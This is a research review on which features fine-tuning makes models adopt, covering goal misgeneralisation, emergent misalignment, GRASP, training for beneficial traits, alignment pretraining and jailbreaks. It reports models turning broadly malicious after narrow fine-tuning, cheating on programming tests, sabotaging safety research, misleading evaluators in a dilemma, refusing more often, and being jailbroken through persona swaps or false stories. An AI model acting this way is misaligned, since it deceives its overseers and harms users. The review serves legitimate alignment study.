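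The results also don't fit neatly with the idea that biased ratings are to blame. OLMo-2's developers released versions from several stages of training, so Gupta and colleagues could see when the change happened. Among questions the model could answer correctly without a cue, it gave in on 5.3% before tuning and on 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, which comes before any training on preferences. The directions at that stage were already very similar to the final ones. Copying helpful answers may have taught the model to rely on whatever the user's message contains. That would also be a proxy, though a more innocent one than flattery, and it leads to the same false answer when the user is wrong.

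Qwen's developers used earlier assistant models to filter the base model's pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this might explain why the base model gave in so often, though they couldn't test the idea. If they are right, a base model can learn an assistant's bad habits from text that assistants wrote or selected. As assistants write more of the text on the internet, safety training may increasingly start from a base model that already behaves like the proxy.

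## Experiments on which of two fitting features a model adopts

SELECTION is the premise that training produces the simplest disposition that fits the training data. Ordinary safety data can't test it well, because nobody has measured how much complexity honesty or approval-seeking adds to a base model. Researchers have learned more from simpler features. They build training data that two features explain equally well, train a model on it, and test the model on cases where the two features predict different outputs.

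### A small example of the design

Suppose we train a model to sort sentences into two classes. Every sentence in class 1 contains the word "the" and has a main verb ending in "-ing", such as "The cats are purring". Sentences in class 0 have neither, such as "A dog barked". The model could sort all the training sentences correctly using either "the" or the verb ending. To see which rule it learned, we then show it "Some cats are purring" and "The dog barked". It has learned the verb rule if it puts the first sentence in class 1 and the second in class 0, and the rule about "the" if it does the opposite.

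If we want the model to learn the verb rule, "the" is the proxy and the test sentences are distinguishing examples. Before running the test, we should check that the model can learn each rule when only that rule fits the training data, since a model that can't recognise main verbs can't prefer a rule about them. We can also measure how strongly the model favours the proxy by counting how many correctly labelled distinguishing examples we have to add to the training data before it switches to the verb rule.

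### An agent that ran past the coin

The coin game that Levine describes comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used this design. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

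An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. In a later experiment on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have got the coin slightly more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, which distinguished the two features, made Langosco and colleagues' agents much more likely to go for it in the test. More such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to fetch them from anywhere in the level.

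In a maze game, the proxy was harder to remove. The agent was rewarded with a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, performance improved as the region grew. But the agent kept using location until the region was quite large, even though this proxy no longer fitted the training data perfectly.

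The CoinRun agent hadn't learned a single proxy either. One component chose actions and another estimated future reward. The second gave its highest estimates to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through every one of the 114 times it got that far. Its actions therefore followed the rule "go right", while its estimates followed "reach the wall". The two components had learned different rules from the same rewards, which is a difficulty for the idea that training picks out a single simplest solution.

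These results fit SELECTION only loosely. Langosco and colleagues thought going right was easier to learn, but they inferred this from the agent having learned it, which is close to what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. The agents also had no pretraining, so they had no concept of a coin to use. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch.

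### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how pretraining changes which features a model adopts. They created 20 ambiguous tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with each of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the" or is capitalised like a title. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising a template.

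Nearly all the models could learn nearly every feature on its own. The exceptions were two grammatical features that models pretrained on less than 100 million words learned poorly. But on the ambiguous tasks, all twelve of the smaller-scale models clearly preferred the surface features overall. Only the public version consistently preferred the grammatical features, and it still often adopted the surface feature.

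The table gives the share of distinguishing examples at which models began to favour the grammatical rule. The last column converts this share into a number of examples out of 10,000, roughly the size of the training sets.

| Words of pretraining | Share of distinguishing examples | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | change still incomplete at 1% | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
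| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| about 30 billion | change already under way at 0% | few or none |

This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic argument. More pretraining made the models more likely to adopt the feature the researchers wanted, and this shift happened long after the models had learned to represent that feature. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", the public version usually learned the grammatical rule without any examples that distinguished the two. The strength of the preference depended on which two features were paired. The models had only a weak tendency to adopt sentence length, but a strong tendency to adopt capitalisation.

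*Think Twice* (2023) later found the same trend in question answering. Models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied less on biased features, but some larger models relied on them more. The paper suggests that further pretraining might make some shortcuts more attractive. For instance, a model might become good enough at spotting names to use them instead of understanding the question. A critic of the optimistic argument would expect this, because a shortcut can also depend on something the model learned in pretraining.

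### Ease of extraction against evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzling failure of BERT, another early language model. After fine-tuning to classify whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activity more than 90% of the time. The training data also contained evidence against relying on word overlap, since 10% of the examples with overlapping words had a label other than implication.

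Lovering and colleagues proposed that a model's choice depends on both the evidence and how easily the model can extract each feature. To measure how easy a feature is to extract, they trained a classifier to detect it, using more and more labelled examples, and added up the bits needed to communicate the labels along the way. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. The ratio of the proxy's total to the intended feature's total is above 1 if the intended feature is easier to extract. This measurement doesn't depend on which feature the model uses, so it avoids the circularity in the CoinRun result.

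They fine-tuned several models on 20 pairs of features. The training data started with 2,000 sentences that fitted both features, and they mixed in distinguishing examples at rates of up to 50%. For each pair, they recorded the lowest rate at which the model became nearly perfect. The easier the intended feature was to extract, the fewer distinguishing examples the model needed. The rank correlation between the ratio and this rate was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the proxy, models adopted it even when no training example favoured it.

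The differences were large in a small network without pretraining, which learned to classify sequences of numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the proxy. When the intended rule was "contains a 1", the network made no errors on the proxy test once 0.1% of the training data distinguished the two rules. When the rule was "the first and last numbers are equal", which took about a thousand times as many bits, it still failed with a much larger share. The ideal learner in the earlier odds calculation could overcome a 50-bit disadvantage with a dozen examples. Real networks can be much worse than that learner at using evidence for a feature that is hard for them to detect.

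In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tried the same approach with reinforcement learning, which safety training often uses. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the intended feature and negatively if it didn't. A second feature usually appeared alongside the intended one. For three intended features of increasing difficulty, the model earned high reward on prompts that distinguished the two features once such prompts made up 1%, 5% and 50% of its training prompts, respectively.

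For the hardest feature, which involved counting spaces, the model stopped using the proxy but didn't learn the intended feature. With so many counterexamples to the proxy, its reward fell sharply on prompts where both features were present. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt said. Similarly, a developer who collects many examples of bad flattery might end up with a model that disagrees with everyone.

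Together, these studies support a modified version of SELECTION. Ease of extraction from the pretrained model predicts which features fine-tuning will use, but it trades off against fit. A network may even use a feature that fits worse if it is easier to extract, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports of earlier experiments on images. Lovering and colleagues also caution that they found only a correlation and haven't shown that making a feature easier to extract would cause a model to use it.

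### Why a concept can be present and unused

In the Waterbirds data set, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matches the bird. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images have a mismatched background, such as a duck in a forest. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version with no mismatched images, so that bird and background predicted the label equally well. Its accuracy was only 38.4% on the combination of bird and background it classified worst.

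When the researchers showed the same network birds on a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy was 94%. A network trained only on such pictures reached 95.5%, so the first network could recognise the birds almost as well. It had given the background too much weight in its final decision.

Kirichenko and colleagues could therefore repair such networks by replacing only the last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which all combinations of bird and background were equally common. On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. This is encouraging for CHEAP USE, since a small change was enough to make behaviour depend on a feature the network already had.

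The way networks learn helps explain why they leave a useful feature unused. In ordinary classification, the pressure to raise the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that label. If the background alone raises *p* from 50% to 99%, the pressure falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the network learns from the bird at a fiftieth of the original rate, however well it represents the bird. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a frequent, strong proxy gets this kind of early lead over the intended feature.

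The same could happen with the 10,000 ratings. A base model may represent whether its answer is honest, but if its prediction of the rater's approval already fits nearly every rating, training will probably do little to make its output depend on honesty.

The Waterbirds networks had already trained on a large collection of photographs, which probably taught them a lot about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pairs of images, with an easy handwritten digit on top and a harder image below. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks scored 0% on pairs that broke the pattern. A simple classifier could still identify the lower image from the networks' activity when that image was another digit or an item of clothing, but it was less successful with cars and trucks. So training can also leave a network without a good representation of the intended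 feature if that feature is hard enough to learn compared with the other one.

Being able to extract a proxy from a model doesn't show that the model relies on it. According to *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), some proxies remain easy to extract from models trained on balanced data, where relying on the proxy alone wouldn't have helped. Finding a concept of approval inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model seeks approval.

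### From planted patterns to personas

Experiments on newer language models give more mixed results. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant patterns in the fine-tuning data of three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one data set, for example, only the preferred answers contained a date. The pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and tested 162 trained models in all.

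Putting the pattern in more of the training examples often lowered accuracy, but in mathematics it made little difference and accuracy sometimes rose. Supervised fine-tuning did better at answering questions about a passage, and the preference methods did better at mathematics. Larger models may have been more robust, but Shuieh and colleagues call this inconclusive. Their data were never fully ambiguous, since even at the higher rate 10% of the examples lacked the pattern. That is ten times the largest share of distinguishing examples in Warstadt and colleagues' study, so it isn't surprising that many of the models still performed reasonably well.

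Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly malicious, is closer to the problem of dispositions. A data set of bad medical advice fits both "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice". *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow version, but the general one is more stable and more efficient. Separate fine-tuning runs also converged on the same direction for general misalignment. This supports one half of the optimistic argument, because the models learned a broad concept more readily than a narrow substitute. It doesn't show whether a model would learn honesty or approval-seeking, because both are broad.

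In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions to the same training problem. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow data as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They could also use a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Both results suggest that what the model already represents strongly influences which solution it learns.

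Accidental patterns can mislead researchers as well as models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a handful of good examples reversed the misalignment almost at once. Answer length explained most of this effect, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. OpenAI's result that 120 examples of secure code realigned a model would be worth checking in a similar way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

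### Removing a correlated persona with GRASP

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. People who collect a data set of insecure code also introduce an unintended feature, such as the persona of a malicious programmer hiding flaws. Every example contains both the task and the persona, so the model learns both, unlike the CoinRun agent, which adopted one feature over the other. The fine-tuned model writes insecure code, as intended, and takes on the persona everywhere else.

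Their method, GRASP, tries to teach the task without the persona, and needs no labels saying what the persona is. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, using a method that freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable update to many of the network's weight matrices.
2. Break each update into components. Each component reads one direction in the model's activity and writes along another. Keep the directions of the largest component, *v* for reading and *u* for writing.
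3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At each training step, remove the part of the proposed change that lies along the saved component.

If *g* is the gradient for one matrix, the last stage replaces it with

*g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ *uv*ᵀ

where ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ measures how much of *g* lies along the component. In a two-dimensional picture with the persona along the first axis, a proposed change of (5, 1) becomes (0, 1). The model keeps whatever it already represented along that direction, and fine-tuning just can't make it rely on the direction more.

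The largest component should be the persona if the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task's push is spread over many directions, and the persona's push is much stronger because the original model gave the persona a low probability. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the component matches the persona, where 1 is a perfect match. If the persona's push is ten times as strong as the task's average push and the task's push is spread over 25 directions, the bound is 0.96 in a large data set. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task's is spread over only four directions, the bound is zero, so the component may not match the persona at all.

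They tested GRASP on three data sets:

- **Insecure code.** After ordinary fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% with incoherent answers excluded. GRASP reduced both figures to zero. The model still wrote vulnerable code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.
- **Bad medical advice.** The data were 7,049 conversations, and the model had 1.5 billion parameters. GRASP lowered misalignment on other topics from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed the style of the medical data as closely as before.
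- **Financial advice from Reddit.** About 70% of the 3,407 documents leaned to the political right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP held it to 0.397.

In the coding experiment, GRASP also held up better with further training than a version that found the persona's direction from labelled answers. With that version, misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two, apparently because the model had learned other directions for the persona. The Reddit result is more mixed. Financial advice scored higher for quality with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning (0.99 against 0.77 on a five-point scale), but both scores were below the original model's 1.69.

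GRASP can sometimes prevent training from increasing a model's reliance on a concept without removing the concept from the model. But it removes whatever component is largest, so someone still has to judge whether that component is unwanted, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest doing by inspecting it. With the 10,000 ratings, honesty and approval would both push in a consistent direction, so the largest component could be either one or a mixture of the two. If it were honesty, GRASP would prevent the model from learning what the developer wanted.

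### Grammar, birds and honesty

Warstadt and colleagues' result supports the optimists if pretraining favours honesty over approval as it favours grammar over capital letters, which is doubtful. Predicting text constantly depends on grammar and seldom on whether a sentence looks like a title, so it makes sense that pretraining taught the models which of these matters. But predicting what people write depends both on what they believe and on what will please their audience. More pretraining should make both concepts easier to extract, and the grammar experiments don't show which would gain more. Applying Lovering and colleagues' measurement to honesty and approval in a base model would be a fairly direct test of DEARER RIVALS.

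The labels also differ. The researchers who studied grammar and birds knew the right answer to every distinguishing example, so a few examples were enough to correct the model. When a rater can't run the repaired software, the rating on a distinguishing example rewards the proxy. Between 10 and 100 distinguishing examples out of 10,000 changed which feature most of Warstadt and colleagues' models adopted. If models are equally sensitive to evidence for approval-seeking, the 40 ratings from fooled raters could be enough to teach it. This is a guess, because Warstadt and colleagues only added examples that favoured the intended feature.

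Grammar and birds are also features of the input, while a model has to apply honesty to its own answers. The CoinRun agent did have to act, but it had no concepts from pretraining.

Deference looks harder to teach than honesty on this evidence. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not help a model use a feature unless pretraining has already made it easy enough to extract. Base models probably have only parts of the intended concept of deference, so developers would probably need many examples of large corrections, such as shutdowns, before a model learned that concept instead of ordinary obedience.

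## How far trained safety behaviour reaches beyond its training data

Developers can't write a training example for every situation a model will meet, so they need what it learns in training to carry over to new situations. It often carries over to very different ones. Training on a few thousand pieces of flawed code can make a model praise Nazis, and rewarding good conduct in medical conversations can make a model cheat less at programming. These results support the optimistic view that training acts on broad traits, but a broad trait can still be a proxy for the one developers intended.

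Suppose safety training teaches a model to act like a good person. Good people are mostly honest, so a good character would fit nearly all of the 10,000 ratings. But many good people would falsely tell a dying man that his estranged son had forgiven him, and a model that never deceives users would not. A good person might also fight to keep their job if an incompetent successor was about to take it, while a deferential model would hand over its work. An experiment can distinguish honesty or deference from good character only if it includes cases like these, and few experiments do.

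### Insecure code and general malice

Emergent misalignment is the best-known example of a trait spreading beyond its training data, though the trait is a harmful one. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the fine-tuning data contained only code.

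How often the model gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues used two main controls. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not in itself the cause. Models in the other control were trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The original study found no misalignment in these models either, which suggests that the apparent motive mattered more than the code. *Conditional misalignment* later found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data did give misaligned answers at a significant rate when the test prompts resembled the training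 prompts.

Wang and colleagues found that bad advice produced more misalignment than bad code, and that subtly wrong advice produced slightly more than obviously wrong advice. The second result makes more sense if the model treats the answers as evidence about a character than if it only copies how bad they are, since an adviser who hides mistakes seems more sinister than one who makes them openly.

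### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The largest model completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Any fine-tuning can lower a model's scores a little, so they counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

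GPT-4o met this standard, but only 2 of the 12 open-weight models met it in both of their training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models the effect grew with size. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more.

Schreiber and Goldstein then tested versions of each model saved during training. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of them, stopping early would have avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they couldn't access, making much smaller updates at each step removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment mostly results from training for too long.

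Most of the models seem to have learned the narrow task first and become broadly malicious later, when they had little left to learn from the data. This fits poorly with a simple version of SELECTION. If the models became malicious because malice was the simplest way to fit the code, the malice should have appeared as they learned the task.

Two findings are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature rose before the misalignment test detected any misalignment, so a checkpoint without significant misalignment may still have some. And when Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, one of the two susceptible models did about as badly after early stopping as after full training.

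Medical data also gave a different result. All 12 models tested became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, typically when they had learned only 39% of the task. Stopping training early could not prevent this in any model without losing more than a tenth of the skill. But reckless medical advice is already close to the test's questions about harm, so the test may partly have measured the training task itself.

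These experiments give a little evidence about whether honesty is separate from the rest of a model's character. After the code training, 15 combinations of model and training run got worse on either general alignment or TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Only five got worse on both. A model can therefore get worse on one without getting worse on the other, which counts against a single good character that training either keeps or destroys. But TruthfulQA measures accuracy more than honesty, so a lower score could mean that a model has become less accurate rather than less honest.

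Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions.

### Good behaviour with exceptions

Because developers rarely train a model only on bad examples, *Conditional misalignment* mixed them with good ones. One experiment trained GPT-4o on thousands of recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but it sometimes gave them when the questions mentioned the sea or fishing. For example, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

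The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of ordinary questions. But with only 20% insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code. Even training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations after the insecure code could leave a model that behaved well on the standard questions but badly when the prompt looked like code.

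This result distinguishes a stable disposition from good conduct by default. A developer who trained a model on 10,000 good conversations and then tested it on ordinary questions would see no difference between the two. The result is weaker evidence about honesty in particular, because the exceptions covered many kinds of bad behaviour at once.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

If a little bad data can spread bad behaviour, good data might work the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks and corrigibility. A language model wrote realistic conversations testing each trait in twelve domains, from medicine to creative writing, along with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a user can't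 find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it is real. The criteria reward the assistant for withdrawing the claim and not inventing another source.

The researchers compared two models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One went through ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of the data with the new conversations and rewarded the beneficial traits. They then tested both models on 53 evaluations that others had built for other purposes, covering deception, scheming, reward hacking, safety and health.

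The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of the 53 tests, and its average score was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. It also did at least as well as the other model on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

A second experiment tested transfer more strictly. The 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the evaluations were unrelated to health. The model improved on 17 of the 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which narrow rules about medicine could hardly explain. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

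The most useful control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the beneficial traits. Training with this reward didn't significantly improve the model on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits significantly improved it on seven. So the gains came from what the reward favoured. This gives reason to doubt that a generic approval signal will make a model honest by itself.

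### How much of the improvement is honesty

Some of the improvement came from caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

To check whether refusals explained the results, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on prompts that both had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gain was about 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measured the trained traits and about 0.06 on the other thirteen. On one test of scheming and two of deception, the difference was between −0.003 and 0.011, so much of the improvement on those three tests may have come from refusing to answer. But on impossible programming tasks, the trained model refused less often than the baseline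 and still cheated much less.

The researchers also considered whether the model had learned to behave well only in tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users, and the trained model did better on 14 of them. However, the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have behaved better when a prompt looked like a test.

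Corrigibility remained a relative weakness of recent models in this study. It was the lowest of seven trait scores for the model with ordinary training, at 0.264, and rewarding the traits raised it to 0.468. That increase was about average for the seven traits, so rewarding deference seems to have worked about as well as rewarding the others. The low starting score would be expected if base models have only parts of the intended concept of deference, but it could also reflect stricter marking, because the criteria differed between traits.

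These results are the best evidence so far that training can spread desirable behaviour well beyond its examples. They don't show whether the model learned honesty specifically or good character in general, because the training rewarded honesty, fairness and concern for people together. Even the health-only version rewarded beneficial behaviour in general. A model that had only learned to satisfy a careful grader would also have earned the same rewards. The trained model improved on MASK, which tests lying under pressure, but a model with good character would usually resist that pressure as well.

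A comparison of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations suggests that good character isn't a very unified trait. If it were, a model that did well on one evaluation would do well on most. The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15 to 21% for randomly shuffled scores. Jagadeesh and colleagues see the shared part as a sign of common underlying tendencies, but it is small enough that a model could have most of a good character and still lack one part of it.

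A more direct test would be to reward a model only for truthfulness, in conversations where the truth is unwelcome and helps no one, and then measure both its honesty and its kindness. If its honesty increased but its kindness didn't, the model would have learned something more specific than good character.

The trained model was also harder to corrupt. Prompts that told it to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average score by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. When the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before reinforcement learning. They point out that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have produced this resistance to fine-tuning.

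### What pretraining text leads a model to expect of AI

A model may also learn how to behave from what people write about AI. To measure this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining*, varying only the text about AI. They filtered out most of that text for one model. For two others, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Each test question described a dilemma and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action when told in a prompt that they were an AI assistant.

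| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The differences shrank after safety training but didn't disappear. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added documents about well-behaved AIs. Adding these documents only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Adding them didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment.

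Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs did better after safety training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may unlearn bad behaviour more easily if it represents that behaviour clearly.

A modest amount of text can change which behaviour a model starts from, which is encouraging for optimists. But models trained on ordinary human writing about AI apparently predict worse behaviour from AI than models trained on no writing about AI. The improvement came from documents that developers wrote to produce it, so it doesn't support the claim that human concepts produce alignment by default.

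The questions come closer than most to testing deference. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. An AI with good values might well choose its own goals. But that option also involves misleading the people who evaluate the successor, which an AI with good character would reject as dishonest, so even this question doesn't cleanly separate deference from good character. The models were also small and only had to pick between two written options, which is much easier than giving something up in the middle of a long task.

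*Alignment midtraining for animals* used the same approach for one value, compassion for animals. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents, many of which described helpful and harmless AI systems as naturally developing empathy for other species. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions with compassionate answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model trained on documents learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

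Training on documents about compassion for animals also increased the model's compassion for people, which the documents never mentioned. A control model trained on documents about urban density did not show the same increase. The compassion training had no significant effect on tests of corrigibility or power-seeking. This is one of the few results that separate a broad good trait from deference, meaning a willingness to accept correction.

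The effect also faded quickly. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training, the two versions scored 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 their scores did not differ significantly. The researchers note that Tice and colleagues found longer-lasting effects, perhaps because that study started from base models, whereas this comparison used a model already trained to follow instructions.

### From cheating on tasks to sabotage

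In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. If a programming task counts as solved when a test passes, the model might rewrite the program to return whatever number the test expects. Such a task is a mislabelled distinguishing example, because honest work scores lower than cheating. FIT therefore fails, much as it does when raters reward a false claim that a repair works.

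In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns to cheat on programming tasks from the company's real training. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat reliably. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded, including trying to sabotage safety research.

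Ordinary safety training then only partly repaired the model, which behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned in some other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* found the same pattern with insecure code. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting, reduced the spread of misalignment.

That last result shows that a model can learn to exploit a test without becoming malicious if the prompt makes the exploit look permitted. It also shows a risk in relying on a model's general good character instead of giving it more specific aims. If a model works honestly only as part of being good, then rewarding dishonest work is evidence that it isn't good, and it may lose its other virtues too. We can't tell from this experiment whether a model with a separate disposition against deceiving people would have kept that disposition.

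### Whether models learned refusal as a narrow rule

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that jailbreaks are a good test of the claim that pretrained human concepts make intended safety behaviour the simplest fit to safety training. "Don't help people cause obvious, serious harm" is a simple rule that appears throughout human writing, and developers have trained models on it for years. The post considers only flagrant cases, where raters would never have approved the harmful answer, so bad labels can't explain why the jailbreaks work. Models also seem able to recognise that such requests are wrong. If training favours simple human concepts, the post argues, this rule should have been one of the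 easiest to teach. Yet superficial changes to a request could still get models to break it, so the post concludes that they must have learned narrower rules that gave the right refusals in training.

One reply argued that some jailbreaks replace the Assistant persona with a character who has no objection to causing harm, so the Assistant can be well aligned but not be the one answering. The post's author agreed that alignment is better attributed to a character than to a network, but answered that people need the whole system to be safe. The optimistic claim then has to include two predictions, that training easily produces a well-aligned character and that this character stays in control. The author considered jailbreaks strong evidence against the second prediction and weak evidence against the first.

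The same critic pointed out that other jailbreaks work by lying to the Assistant. The user invents circumstances in which answering would be right, and the model believes a story that few people would. The model is gullible in these cases, but its moral reasoning may be fine. The critic took this as a sign that the model has absorbed a moral system, since moral arguments wouldn't otherwise affect its behaviour. Someone else replied that many jailbreaks contain no argument and look like gibberish.

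Both sides are partly right, because jailbreaks have several causes. When a false story gets the model to comply, the model has a faulty belief. The narrow-rule explanation is more plausible for jailbreaks that only change the wording in a meaningless way. The earlier finding that models accept some requests even while representing them as harmful supports that explanation.

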